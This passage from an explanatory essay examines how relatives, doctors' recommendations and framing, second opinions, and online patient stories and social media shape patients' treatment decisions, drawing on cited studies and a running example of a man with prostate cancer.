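Relatives also try to change the patient's mind. Rini, Jandorf and colleagues (2011), in *Interpersonal influences on patients' surgical decision making*, studied 91 people with inflammatory bowel disease whose doctors had referred them for surgery to remove the colon. These patients' partners, relatives and friends influenced the decision in four ways: persuasion, help with understanding, indirect influence and negative influence. Patients were more likely to have the operation if someone had used persuasion. They were less likely to have it, and felt more torn about the decision, if someone had used negative tactics. Patients who had received help with understanding felt less torn.

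These results suggest that how relatives try to influence a patient matters, as well as which choice they favour. A relative who explains the options can leave the patient surer of the choice, while one who applies pressure can leave them undecided and untreated. However, the study was small, and it measured everything at one time, so the cause could run the other way. Families may use harsher tactics when a patient is already wavering, and patients who regret not having surgery may remember their family's behaviour as worse than it was. The patients' doctors had also already referred them for an operation, so families who argued for surgery were encouraging a step the patients were already heading towards. The same persuasion might achieve less against a doctor's advice.

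In the Korean interviews, relatives mostly pressed for treatment. One grandmother said that she was going to die anyway and saw no point in wasting money. Her granddaughter, who worked at a hospital, kept persuading her until she said she would do whatever she was told. All the relatives who had tried to persuade a reluctant patient reported success, probably because the researchers recruited families of people receiving treatment at university hospitals, which made families who had failed less likely to be interviewed. Another granddaughter, who saw her grandmother's skin itch and peel during the chemotherapy that the family had recommended, wondered whether it had been the right decision.

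Patients don't give parents, partners and friends equal authority. *Elective orthognathic surgery*, a synthesis of interviews about operations to realign the jaw, found that patients treated their parents' opinions as authoritative, while partners and friends usually left the choice to the patient. Some patients had already decided and talked to others only for confirmation. In the vaccination experiment, however, the partner was the most influential adviser, so the ranking may depend on the patient's age and on whose life the decision affects.

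### Practical care and money

Relatives can change which treatments are realistic without expressing an opinion. For example, a patient may reject an operation because nobody could look after them afterwards. *Perceived and Actual Quality of Life With Ulcerative Colitis* found that patients with this disease, which inflames the colon, were more likely to have had their colon removed if they had more social support. The odds were 1.2 times as high for each additional person counted. Support may have made the operation possible, although people with many dependants or helpers could differ from lonelier patients in other ways.

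Money also affects treatment decisions where patients pay for their own care. Most of the patients in Kolkata had no health insurance, and many families had sold land, houses, cattle or jewellery. One of the Korean doctors had seen patients give up treatment because they could not afford it or had nobody to care for them.

This kind of help creates obligations. A woman with breast cancer in Kolkata blamed herself because her illness was making her son miss his exams. A patient may accept a treatment because the family has already sacrificed so much for it, or refuse one to spare the family the expense. Both can happen without anyone pressuring the patient, so a doctor who asks only about pressure from relatives would miss them.

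### Deciding in the patient's place

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, doctors in many countries ask the next of kin to choose what the patient would have wanted. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) calls this substituted judgment. In England, relatives have no automatic power to decide for an adult. Unless the patient has appointed someone to decide, doctors act in the patient's best interests after consulting the family.

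Relatives seem to try to follow the patient's wishes. In *Families' experiences of surrogate decision-making and challenges of shared decision-making*, they reported decisions that were closer to what the patient wanted than to what they wanted themselves, and those who put the patient's wishes first were more satisfied afterwards. But they may not know what those wishes are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that asked patients and their chosen or likely decision makers about the same imaginary situations. The decision makers predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Many relatives also feel unprepared. *Care and Treatment Decisions in Cancer* cites 2015 American data in which 40% of people caring for someone with cancer wanted more help with end-of-life decisions, compared with 21% of other caregivers.

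Some families decide for patients who could decide for themselves. One patient quoted in *A mixed methods systematic review of cancer treatment decision-making in vulnerable populations* asked about avoiding surgery. The patient's child said no, and the patient concluded, "I do not have a choice". When a patient can decide, the family's authority depends entirely on the patient and the doctor going along with it.

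### Differences between countries

Families appear to have more say in India and East Asia than in Western Europe and North America, but the difference is smaller and less uniform than people often assume. A Korean nurse told Park and colleagues that many children regard leaving a parent untreated as a failure of filial duty, the respect and care that children owe their parents in Confucian tradition. Yet in an earlier Korean survey cited in the same study, only 14% of patients and 22% of relatives put the family's opinion first when patient and family disagreed. In the Chinese bladder cancer survey, doctors made the decision more than four times as often as families did.

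Differences within a country can be just as large. Hobbs and colleagues estimated that families controlled the decisions of 12.8% of Chinese-speaking Asian patients in the United States and 1.3% of white patients, after adjusting for differences such as age and income. Only about 4% of all the interviews were in Chinese or Spanish, so the 12.8% estimate is based on few people. Among Hispanic patients, 57% of those interviewed in Spanish shared decisions equally with their families, compared with 48% of those interviewed in English, the same share as among white patients. This gap may reflect how far patients have adopted American customs. It may also arise because patients who don't speak the doctor's language need a relative to translate, which inevitably gives that relative a say in the decision.

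To separate the effects of culture from those of circumstances, Alden, Friend and colleagues (*Who decides*, 2017) presented six hypothetical illnesses to about 290 people in each of seven countries: Australia, China, India, Malaysia, South Korea, Thailand and the United States. How much family involvement people wanted depended largely on the individual and much less on whether they lived in the East or the West. Scherr, Reifegerste and colleagues (*Family involvement in medical decision making in Europe and the United States*, 2022) found a similar pattern among 2,750 people in Austria, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, with wishes varying widely within every country. People who saw themselves as closely bound to others, or who believed more strongly in social hierarchy, wanted their families more involved.

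The respondents to the seven-country survey were middle-aged city dwellers who answered online, and they probably have little in common with the villagers in the Kolkata hospital. They also reported their preferences, and actual practice may differ more between countries than preferences do. Korean relatives explain the diagnosis partly because consultations are short, and Indian relatives who sell their land to pay for an operation can hardly be excluded from discussing it. Some of the family involvement that looks cultural might therefore change if consultations were longer or relatives did not have to pay for treatment.

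Keeping relatives out of treatment decisions is a custom that does not suit every patient. *Cultural and religious influences on shared decision-making in treatment escalation planning* reports interviews about how far doctors should go if an older person's condition suddenly worsens. Some patients, particularly of African and South Asian background, wanted a trusted relative to speak for them. Some patients also thought families should share the decision so that nobody would blame the doctors later. Doctors can't tell from a patient's background whether the patient wants relatives involved, but asking takes less than a minute.

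### Can a choice made for the family be free?

Some people in the dispute over autonomy argue that pressure from relatives undermines consent. A nurse in the Korean study took this view, saying that patients want to make their own choices but feel guilty and worry about what their families think. On this view, a patient who continues chemotherapy only because her children insist has let them make a decision that should be hers, because she has to endure the treatment.

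Defenders of family involvement start from relational autonomy, the idea that people form their values and make their choices within relationships. A mother who accepts treatment so that she can live to see her daughter finish school, for example, is acting on her own values. *Family involvement in medical decision making* (1996), based on interviews with 39 patients and relatives, describes the family as supporting the patient and defending the patient's autonomy, but also as being affected by the decision. The philosopher John Hardwig goes further in *What About the Family?* (1990), arguing that patients can have a duty to consider how their treatment will affect the people around them.

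One weakness of the relational view is that it could count obedience as autonomy. A woman who has learned over thirty years never to contradict her husband also formed her values in a relationship, but calling her obedience autonomous would excuse the person who taught it to her. Defenders of the view therefore need to distinguish values she holds from demands she submits to. The most plausible test is whether she could question and refuse a demand, and that ability is close to what critics of family pressure want to protect.

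In English law, a relative's persuasion becomes undue influence when it overbears the patient's independence. The Court of Appeal set this test in *Re T* (1992), in which a young woman refused a blood transfusion after a visit from her mother. Relatives may advise and persuade a patient, even strongly, but a refusal is not valid if the patient no longer means it and is only trying to satisfy someone else or get some peace. Lord Donaldson told doctors to consider the patient's strength of will, which pain, tiredness and depression can weaken, and the patient's relationship with the persuader, because a parent or spouse may be especially hard to resist. An ethical test would also cover lies, threats and concealment by the relative, but neither test depends on whether the decision is wise.

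Suppose a woman with incurable bowel cancer would rather stop treatment but accepts more chemotherapy because her children beg her to. If she understands that it may give her a few more months and will probably make her ill, and says in private that she wants to give her children that time, her choice passes both tests because she has her own reason for it. If her children have hidden from her that the cancer is incurable, her choice fails the ethical test, and her consent may also be invalid because she has misunderstood what the treatment can do. The case of the Korean grandmother who agreed to do whatever she was told is less clear. She may have trusted her granddaughter's knowledge, or she may have been too tired to keep arguing. Her doctor could learn more by asking what she hoped the treatment would achieve, and could ask again when the side effects began, since she remained free to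 stop.

If a woman refuses an operation that would probably cure her because her husband objects, we can't conclude anything from his objection alone. Wendy Van de Bogart, an American patient interviewed by CURE, a magazine for people with cancer, felt torn when her husband questioned the need for six months of chemotherapy that could affect her heart. She decided to try it anyway, and he supported her. Her cardiologist then advised against it for much the same reason as her husband.

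It would be more useful to ask the woman, with her husband out of the room, what would happen if she had the operation than to ask what she would choose if he had no opinion. She might want the operation for herself and still reasonably put her marriage first, so the second question would not settle whether her refusal is her own. If he would be upset for a while, she is free to refuse surgery for his sake, and her doctors have to accept it. If she expects him to hit her or throw her out, her refusal is probably not her own. The legal test works less well if he would simply decline to look after her or the children while she recovers. The decision would be hers, but she would be refusing for lack of help, and she might change her mind if a doctor arranged a home nurse.

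## Doctors' recommendations and how they are worded

Doctors influence a treatment decision well before they recommend anything, by choosing which options to mention and how to describe the risks. They also often set a default, the treatment that will go ahead unless the patient objects. How much this affects the patient depends largely on trust. *Factors influencing patients' receptiveness to evidence-based recommendations during the clinical encounter* (2017) reports on focus groups in which 70 people in the Washington, DC area discussed hypothetical medical decisions. Of the influences they described on whether they would accept advice, their relationship with the doctor was the strongest. They trusted doctors who had known them for years and were warier of specialists they had just met.

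### Which options the patient hears about

Doctors who agree about the evidence can still offer different treatments. Brouwers, Makarski and colleagues (2014), in *A mixed methods approach to understand variation in lung cancer practice*, studied care in Ontario, Canada, where a guideline recommended chemotherapy after surgery for some stages of lung cancer. In their survey, 95% of the doctors who responded agreed with the guideline. Yet 38% of patients at those stages had no further treatment in the four months after surgery, and the share ranged from 25% to 59% between regions. Doctors' habits explain only part of this variation, because some regions had only a few dozen cases and some patients were too frail for chemotherapy or refused it.

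Interviews with 16 doctors and 5 administrators suggested that how doctors presented the options depended on whether they favoured aggressive or cautious treatment, and on their memories of how earlier patients had fared. Doctors also considered the patient's home life, and thought people who lived alone or had no transport were worse candidates for chemotherapy because its side effects can be hard to manage without help. This concern is reasonable, but a doctor who acts on it without telling the patient may rule out a treatment that the patient could have managed with a neighbour's help.

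According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a review of research on consultations, doctors in the 1960s mostly told patients what to take, whereas doctors today more often suggest a treatment or offer several. Even when doctors list every option, they may narrow the choice by indicating which one they prefer or ruling some out as they go.

A default can form long before the patient has to decide. For *The role of healthcare professionals' communication in trial participation decisions*, Farrar, Elliott and colleagues (2024) recorded 20 consultations in which staff discussed joining one of three British trials, and interviewed 42 patients. One patient, whom they call Mr Cole, had failing kidneys. A nurse had shown him the kinds of dialysis, and he had picked one before he heard of a trial comparing preparation for dialysis with care that avoids dialysis where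 possible. He told the interviewer that he didn't want dialysis, but he declined the trial because "everything has been geared up for that".

### Experiments on recommendations

To isolate the effect of a recommendation, researchers keep the medical facts the same and vary only the advice. In *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions* (2002), Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues gave 102 volunteers online descriptions of imaginary illnesses for which one treatment was obviously best. In some scenarios the doctor recommended that treatment, in others the doctor advised against it, and in the rest the doctor gave no advice. Advice against the best treatment led people away from the choice they made when they had no advice. Some may have assumed that the doctor knew something the description left out, which would often be sensible in a real clinic.

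When the best treatment depends on the patient's preferences, medically sound advice can still conflict with what the patient wants. Mendel and colleagues (2012) asked 102 hospital patients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis to choose between two drugs in an imaginary scenario, then told each patient that a doctor recommended the other drug. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis switched. Those who switched were less satisfied with their decision than those who kept their first choice.

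Under most models of shared decision-making, doctors should wait until patients have worked out what they want before recommending a treatment. Hamann, Kissling and Mendel (2016), in *Does it matter whether physicians' recommendations are given early or late*, tested the effect of this timing on 208 hospital patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The patients chose between two invented drugs that worked equally well but had different side effects, such as tiredness or a dry mouth. The doctor's written advice always favoured the drug that was less popular in a pretest.

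| When patients received the advice | Chose the recommended drug |
|---|---|
| Never | 42% |
| With the descriptions of the drugs | 51% |
| After making a first choice | 71% |

In the last group, 27 of the 47 patients who had first chosen the other drug changed their minds. Forming a preference first did not stop the advice from swaying them, although writing down an answer first had helped the students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment resist influence. The difference between 42% and 51% is small enough to be due to chance, so the early advice may have had no effect. The procedure may explain part of the late effect, because asking people to choose again just after a doctor has disagreed with them suggests their first answer was wrong. A real doctor who waits to give advice can also ask why the patient prefers the other drug, which nobody did here.

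Later experiments found that advice changes preferences, but the size of the effect varied. In *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021) showed 684 people in the Netherlands, nearly half of them patients, a video of a doctor describing two treatments. In half of the versions, he added that he had very good experiences with one of them. On a scale from 0 (that treatment) to 10 (the other), the average preference was 5.3 without the remark and 4.7 with it. The remark did not measurably change how much people trusted him or how free they felt to take part in the decision. Most participants (88%) expected a doctor's preference to influence them at least somewhat, and 81% said they would welcome that.

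*The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* (Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues, 2020) found a much larger effect. Its 201 participants, nearly all of them university students, imagined that they had torn a knee ligament, an injury for which surgery and physiotherapy usually work equally well. They then listened to a recording of a doctor who recommended one or the other, but who also told them that the choice should depend on their own preferences. On a scale from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy), the average preference was 3.5 after advice to have surgery and 5.6 after advice to have physiotherapy.

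The studies' designs explain part of the difference between these two results. Meinhardt and colleagues compared two opposite recommendations, so the gap is about twice as large as it would be if they had compared one recommendation with none. Their doctor also gave explicit advice, while the Dutch doctor only mentioned his good experiences. In both experiments, nobody had to undergo the treatment they chose.

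*Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2017) examined the real treatment decisions of 257 men whose prostate cancer had not spread. The urologist's recommendation, which depended mainly on the patient's age and biopsy results, influenced treatment more than the patient's own preferences did. Peter Ubel, one of the study's authors, told MDedge, a news site for doctors, that the men's leanings before they saw the doctor "had no influence on what treatment they got". However, a worrying biopsy can lead the urologist to recommend surgery and the patient to want it, so the recommendation may have influenced treatment less than the study suggests.

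### Describing the same risk in different words

In the classic experiment on framing, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with other illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer. They could choose surgery, which offered a better chance of being alive after five years but carried an immediate risk of death, or radiotherapy, which did not. Some people read that 90 of every 100 patients survive the operation, and others that 10 of every 100 die. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% chose radiotherapy when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths. The wording affected doctors no less, with 84% choosing surgery when given the survival figures and 50% when given the mortality figures. Tversky and Kahneman's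 explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger gain than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

Later research suggests that framing often has a much smaller effect. Cochrane's *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words* reviewed 35 studies of 16,342 people and concluded that framing may have little if any consistent effect on what people do. But its search for studies ended in 2007, and only one of the 35 studies measured how behaviour changed when researchers described the same fact positively or negatively, as McNeil and colleagues did. Across the eleven studies that measured how persuasive such wording was, the average effect was close to zero, though results varied for reasons the reviewers could not explain.

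More recent experiments have also had mixed results. In *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, 91 students read positive or negative summaries of medical research, and the wording made no clear difference to how willing they were to use the treatments. But *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* replicated McNeil and colleagues' result. People who saw only death rates were less inclined to choose surgery than people who saw survival rates or both. The effect may be strongest when a patient has to accept an immediate risk of death for a better chance later, as in the lung cancer example. Giving patients both death and survival rates is an easy precaution against it.

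Doctors can also describe a benefit in relative or absolute terms, and this seems to matter more. *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making*, an article on prostate cancer screening, cites a study in which patients chose between two equally effective drugs. Of these patients, 57% chose the drug whose benefit was described in relative terms, and only 15% chose the one described in absolute terms. *What do we know about communicating risk?* describes a similar result for blood pressure drugs. Few patients said they would refuse treatment when they heard only the relative reduction in risk, but 23% said they would after hearing the absolute reduction.

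Ray's urologist could accurately describe the ProtecT results in relative or absolute terms. Over 15 years, cancer spread in 9.4% of the men assigned to monitoring and 4.7% of those assigned to surgery. The urologist could say that surgery halves the risk of spread, or that it prevents spread in about 5 men out of 100, which means about 21 men must have the operation for it to prevent spread in one of them. Ray's wife would probably remember that surgery halves the risk, but the absolute figures are more useful to Ray because he can compare them directly with his chance of leaking urine.

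The way a condition is described can also influence which treatment patients prefer. In *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations*, American adults read different messages about the same knee scan, which showed a tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the joint. People whose message called the tear "damage" were more likely to want invasive treatment than those who read a neutral message or one that called it degenerative.

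### What doctors say in real consultations

A trial is justified only if nobody knows which treatment is better, so the trial consultations that Farrar and colleagues recorded are a good test of neutral wording. Many of the staff said that nobody knew, but then weakened the message. Ms Jones, who had breast cancer, was invited to a trial investigating whether a genetic test could identify women who don't need chemotherapy. Her oncologist told her that he would "feel very anxious" if she did not have chemotherapy. She declined the trial and later told the interviewer that he had said chemotherapy was right for her. Ms Campbell was invited to the same trial, and her oncologist said that chemotherapy was not worth going through for a 2% benefit. She also declined, and was glad that he had been honest. Their cancers may have differed, but both women heard a recommendation about a question the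 trial had yet to answer.

Patients can also hear a recommendation that the doctor didn't intend. Mr Daniels had mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, and his trial compared chemotherapy alone with chemotherapy plus surgery. The surgeon said his own results looked "fantastic", but that this might be because he picked the strongest patients, "like you". He was correctly explaining why those results could not show whether surgery worked, but Mr Daniels took the remark as encouragement and concluded that surgery was, on balance, the better option. When the trial published its results in 2024, patients assigned to chemotherapy plus surgery had survived for less time on average than those assigned to chemotherapy alone.

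Farrar and colleagues chose trials they expected would have difficulty recruiting patients, so these consultations may have been harder than most. Even so, many patients described the decision as their own. This fits the Dutch experiment, in which the doctor's remark changed people's preferences without making them feel less involved.

### When it is reasonable to follow the doctor

Patients have good reasons to rely on a doctor, who knows more medicine than they do and has examined them and seen their test results. Unlike a relative or a stranger on a forum, a doctor must also answer to a regulator for bad advice. Ubel says in American Medical News (2011) that doctors can set aside emotions that might mislead a patient. The article covers a survey in which he and two colleagues asked doctors to choose between two operations for bowel cancer. One had a higher death rate but avoided some unpleasant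 lasting complications. About 38% of the doctors would have chosen it for themselves, but only 25% recommended it to a patient. Patients may therefore get different advice if they ask what the doctor would do rather than what they should do.

These reasons apply to medical facts more than to values. In *Therapy preferences in melanoma treatment* (Weiss, Kirchberger and Heinzerling, 2020), German doctors and patients with melanoma, a skin cancer, considered two treatments. One would extend life by 19 months with severe side effects, and the other by 9 months with fewer. The longer extension appealed to 70% of the doctors but only 45% of the patients, though each group had only about 30 people, so the exact gap is uncertain. Since 67% of the patients said their doctor's advice was important to their decision, some might end up with a treatment that suits the doctor's values better than their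 own.

Ray can reasonably accept his urologist's estimate of how likely his cancer is to spread. The urologist has no special knowledge of how much Ray would mind wearing pads, or how well he would sleep with an untreated cancer. A recommendation usually combines a medical estimate with a judgement about what the patient would mind most, and Ray could separate the two by asking whether the urologist would give the same advice to a man who feared cancer more than incontinence.

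Patients also have reason to be cautious when specialists recommend their own procedure. Fowler and colleagues (2000) surveyed American urologists, who operate on prostate cancer, and radiation oncologists, who treat it with radiation. For men with a moderately aggressive cancer that had not spread and at least ten years to live, 93% of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists considered the two treatments equally good. Both groups had access to the same research. Specialists may sincerely believe in the treatment they chose to learn, and they regularly see it succeed.

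Admitting this bias does not necessarily protect the patient. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel studied consultations in which surgeons told men with prostate cancer that surgeons tend to favour surgery. According to University of Utah Health (2016), the men trusted these surgeons more and were more likely to have the operation. They may have taken the admission as a sign of honesty rather than a reason to give the advice less weight. Ray's urologist recommends monitoring although he could operate himself. Specialty bias would push him towards surgery, so his advice deserves more trust on this point.

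Doctors who earn more by treating more patients have another reason to recommend treatment. Mitchell (2013) used American insurance claims to compare urologists who had bought a stake in radiotherapy services with similar urologists who had not. The share of prostate cancer patients given an expensive form of radiotherapy rose from 13% to 32% among the owners after the purchase, and from 14% to 16% among the others over the same period. The owners had used it no more than the others before they invested, so money is a likelier explanation than an existing preference for radiotherapy. Patients seldom know how their doctor is paid.

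### What a second opinion changes

A second doctor can check both a recommendation and the facts behind it. Another pathologist could re-examine Ray's biopsy, for example, and a higher grade of cancer would weaken the case for monitoring. Payne and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of second opinions sought by patients and found that 10% to 62% led to a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. The range is wide partly because the studies covered very different illnesses. People who seek second opinions tend to have difficult cases or doubts about the first doctor, so the figures would probably be lower for patients in general. A changed opinion is not always a better one, and few studies followed patients for long enough to find out whether it was.

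Second opinions on prostate cancer often seem to leave the treatment unchanged. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 2,400 men in the Philadelphia area, of whom 40% had consulted a second urologist. Overall, these men were about as likely as the others to have surgery or radiotherapy. Many had wanted more information or the best available doctor, and some may have wanted confirmation of the first opinion. A second urologist has the same training as the first, so may have the same bias. A radiation oncologist, or a doctor who would earn nothing from either treatment, would be a better check on a surgeon's advice to operate.

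Patients who most need a second opinion may not think of getting one. People in the Washington focus groups said they would seek one if they distrusted their doctor, but even a fully trusted doctor's advice can reflect their specialty. If two doctors disagree, the patient can ask each of them why. If they read the scan differently, a third specialist can look at it. If they agree about the scan and the risks but one would operate and the other would wait, they are probably weighing the outcomes differently, and the choice should depend on the patient's own values.

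## Online information, patient stories and social media

A patient can read hundreds of opinions online in an evening, while getting a second opinion usually takes weeks. Some of what patients find is reference information, such as a cancer charity's description of an operation, and some is patient stories, in which people describe their own illness or treatment. Ray can learn from reference information how often monitored cancers spread, and from a patient story what years of monitoring feel like. The rest is promotion, which may include both but comes from people who have something to sell or a following to keep, and who therefore gain if readers believe it.

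A single website can combine information, patient stories and social media. HysterSisters.com, a support community for women having a hysterectomy (removal of the womb), has registered nearly 300,000 women since 1998. Pitter, Simmonds and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Different Surgical Modalities for Hysterectomy on Satisfaction*, surveyed its members and found that those whose surgeons had used a robot were the most likely to recommend their type of operation. Two of the four researchers worked for Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots, one of them in marketing. Only about 7% of the women who received the community's newsletter completed the survey. The result may still be right, but a woman who read about it could easily mistake it for the independent opinion of thousands of patients.

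### How search engines and feeds choose what patients see

A search engine looks for pages that match the words of a query, then ranks them by signs of relevance and quality, such as how many other sites link to them. Companies can pay to place advertisements above the results. Because the search engine matches words, the results depend heavily on how the patient phrases the query. If Ray searches for "low-risk prostate cancer treatment options", he will probably find pages from hospitals and charities. If he searches for "cancer spread during active surveillance", he will find accounts of that happening, however rare it is.

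Social media feeds show users posts without their having to search. The platform's software predicts which posts a user is likely to watch, share or comment on, largely from what that user has watched before, and shows those first. Someone who watches a video about a miracle cure to the end will probably see more like it. A frightening or hopeful personal story tends to hold people's attention better than a table of survival rates, and accuracy affects the order of posts only if the company designs the software to account for it.

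Forums can mislead without any such software, because people with problems write more. In the North American study of monitored men, the cancer spread in about 1.4% of them within ten years. Suppose 1,000 such men join a forum. If each of the 14 whose cancer spreads writes 40 posts and each of the others writes one, more than a third of the posts will come from those 14. Even if every post were true, Ray would greatly overestimate his own risk from reading them.

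No experiment has yet measured how search rankings or feeds change real treatment decisions, but one on home birth comes close. *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?* (Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues, 2021) describes how Witteman and colleagues showed people social media comments about giving birth at home. One-sided comments changed people's attitudes, especially if they included personal stories, and negative stories had the most effect. Comments that reflected several points of view had no effect. This suggests that a feed does more harm if it repeats one side than if it occasionally shows an alarming story.

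### Why one story can outweigh statistics

A patient story is easy to follow because the storyteller has already decided which facts matter. *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?* (Bekker, Winterbottom and colleagues, 2013) lists several ways such stories can bias readers. Readers may remember other facts less well, argue with the story less than they would with a statistic, and adopt the storyteller's values along with the information. A man who writes "I couldn't live with cancer inside me" is describing his own priorities, but a reader may take this as a fact about monitoring the cancer.

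Readers can also become so absorbed in a story that they stop questioning it, which psychologists call narrative transportation. Shaffer and colleagues report that this happens most when the plot is believable and the character is relatable. Warning readers that a source is unreliable may not help much. In one experiment they cite, people gave stories about vaccine side effects as much weight when they came from an anti-vaccination website as when they came from a neutral news site.

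The same thing happens when a friend tells the story, as with the man who chose surgery after hearing about his colleague's catheter. First-person stories are about twice as persuasive as third-person ones, according to Bekker and colleagues, so Ray's brother's account should have more influence than a stranger's account of somebody else's operation. A friend also has the patient's trust and, unlike a video, can answer questions.

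It is reasonable to learn from patients' stories what a treatment is like, but they are much worse evidence that it works, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. Fenbendazole, a deworming drug for animals, became popular as a cancer remedy in large part because of an American, Joe Tippens. According to MedShadow's *Ivermectin Isn’t a Proven Cure*, he said that he had secretly taken it while he was in a trial of a cancer drug, so his recovery cannot show which drug, if either, helped him. A case report, *Metastatic melanoma with initial ctdna decline and radiographic response*, describes a patient whose skin cancer shrank while taking deworming drugs and no standard treatment. The doctors thought that the patient's own immune system was the most plausible explanation.

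### Experiments that change the stories but not the statistics

Researchers test whether stories can override statistics by giving everyone the same figures and changing only the stories. Ubel and colleagues (2001) asked people called for jury service in Philadelphia to imagine they had angina, chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. They could choose bypass surgery, which helped 75% of patients, or angioplasty (widening the artery with a small balloon), which helped 50%. Most participants also read short accounts by invented patients, some who had benefited from the treatment and some who had not.

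| Study | Angioplasty stories (helped / not helped) | Bypass stories (helped / not helped) | Chose bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 44% |
| First | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 30% |
| Second | none | none | 58% |
| Second | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 37% |
| Second | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 34% |

In the first study, fewer people chose bypass surgery when the stories made it look no more successful than angioplasty, even though they had just read that it was more successful. They apparently treated the stories of a few invented patients as extra evidence about the success rate. In the second study, both versions had four stories about bypass surgery, and changing the proportion of successes made almost no difference. The number of stories may therefore partly explain the first result, since in that study the version with three successes had twice as many stories about bypass surgery as the version with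 one.

More surprisingly, people who read no stories chose bypass surgery far more often than people who read stories in exactly the right proportions. A website could therefore change what patients choose even if its stories matched the statistics. One possible reason is that a failed bypass is more upsetting to read about than a failed angioplasty, because a surgeon has opened the patient's chest. But some people may have chosen angioplasty because the stories made them realise how much they would dislike major surgery, which is a sensible reason, so 58% is not necessarily the correct figure.

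Better presentation of the statistics can reduce the effect of anecdotes. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) found that 27% of people who read anecdotes chose bypass surgery, compared with 40% of those who also saw a pictograph, a diagram showing how many patients in a group are helped. A patient who has only a story and a percentage could draw one, for example by colouring in 75 squares out of 100 for a treatment that helps 75% of patients.

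A story's influence also depends on its subject. Stories about how patients made their decision seem safer than stories about the outcome. In *Decision aids to prepare patients for shared decision making*, people read accounts of how others had chosen a treatment for a torn knee ligament or a method of contraception, with the outcomes left out, and their preferences did not measurably change. Shaffer and colleagues also describe an experiment on prostate cancer screening in which stories about physical harm made people less keen to have the test, but stories about emotional harm or about finding cancers that never needed treatment did not. If Ray hears from a man who regrets his operation, a story about leaking urine would probably affect him more than one about unnecessary surgery.

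### What reviews of decision aids conclude

Designers of decision aids have studied patient stories closely because they have to decide whether to include them. Bekker and colleagues reviewed 13 studies that compared decision aids with and without stories. In all 13, the stories changed people's judgements or choices, but there was too little evidence that they helped people make better-informed decisions. Most of the studies asked people to make hypothetical choices.

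The effect looks less consistent in the later review by Shaffer and colleagues, which considered 170 newer articles, most of them about health messages rather than decision aids. Stories were generally persuasive, but the average effect was small, and nobody has established that they persuade better than statistics. Some studies found no effect. *The Effect of Testimonials in Patient Decision Aids*, for example, describes a trial in which 200 women imagined having early breast cancer and watched a DVD about their options, either with or without women's own accounts. Shaffer and colleagues report that, in research on a breast cancer decision aid, adding stories did not change which treatment people preferred. The stories may have made little difference because people already had clear facts about both options.

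Shaffer and colleagues decided against recommending that decision aids be required to include stories. They considered stories about outcomes especially unsuitable when the options are medically balanced, but thought that stories about making a decision or living with a treatment could be useful. For instance, stories sometimes help people predict more accurately how they would feel after a treatment. Stories did least harm when they were balanced and presented alongside statistics, which is rare on social media because feeds have no editor to do this.

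### How often patients say the internet changed their care

The share of patients who say the internet influenced their care varies widely between surveys. *Internet Access and Use by Patients with Gynecologic Malignancies* (Bach, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) reported that 26 of 114 women (23%) at a German clinic for gynaecological cancer said they had found information online that changed their treatment. *Cancer-Related Internet Use and Its Association With Patient Decision Making* (George, Iwuanyanwu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed patients at a clinic in Houston, Texas, that runs early trials of cancer drugs. Of those who had used the internet for reasons related to their cancer, 42% said it had influenced their decision to come to that hospital, but 81% said it had no influence on their decision to join a trial.

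Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked about. Patients can choose a hospital largely by themselves, from its reputation and website, but to join an early trial they need a doctor to offer them a place and confirm that they qualify. At the clinic, 89% of the patients also said they had chosen their trial doctor on the advice of the doctor who referred them. The wording of the questions also matters. The 42% includes 16% who said that the internet had influenced them only "somewhat", whereas the German patients reported that their treatment had changed.

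Who is counted can change the figures just as much. The researchers in Cologne invited 688 women, of whom 150 took part and 114 answered this question. If none of the other women invited had changed treatment because of the internet, the true share would be under 4%. The real figure is probably higher than this lower limit, but women who care about online information may have been keener to fill in a questionnaire about it. In Houston, the 42% covers only patients who used the internet for their cancer. The same 72 people make up 25% of all 291 patients who completed the questionnaire.

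Neither survey asked whether the change was for the better. A woman in Cologne who found a better surgeon and one who gave up chemotherapy for a special diet could both have said their treatment changed. Only 9 women said they had found a new treatment online, so most of the 26 must have changed their care in some other way. Both surveys took place in cancer clinics, which people who have rejected conventional treatment are unlikely to attend. This may help explain why nearly all the Houston patients said online information had not led them to ignore their doctor's advice.

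### Social media and checking with a doctor

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 60% used social media for health information or advice at least occasionally. 31% did so at least monthly, about the same share as used AI chatbots that often. Daily use of social media for this purpose had risen from 11% in July 2025 to 16%.

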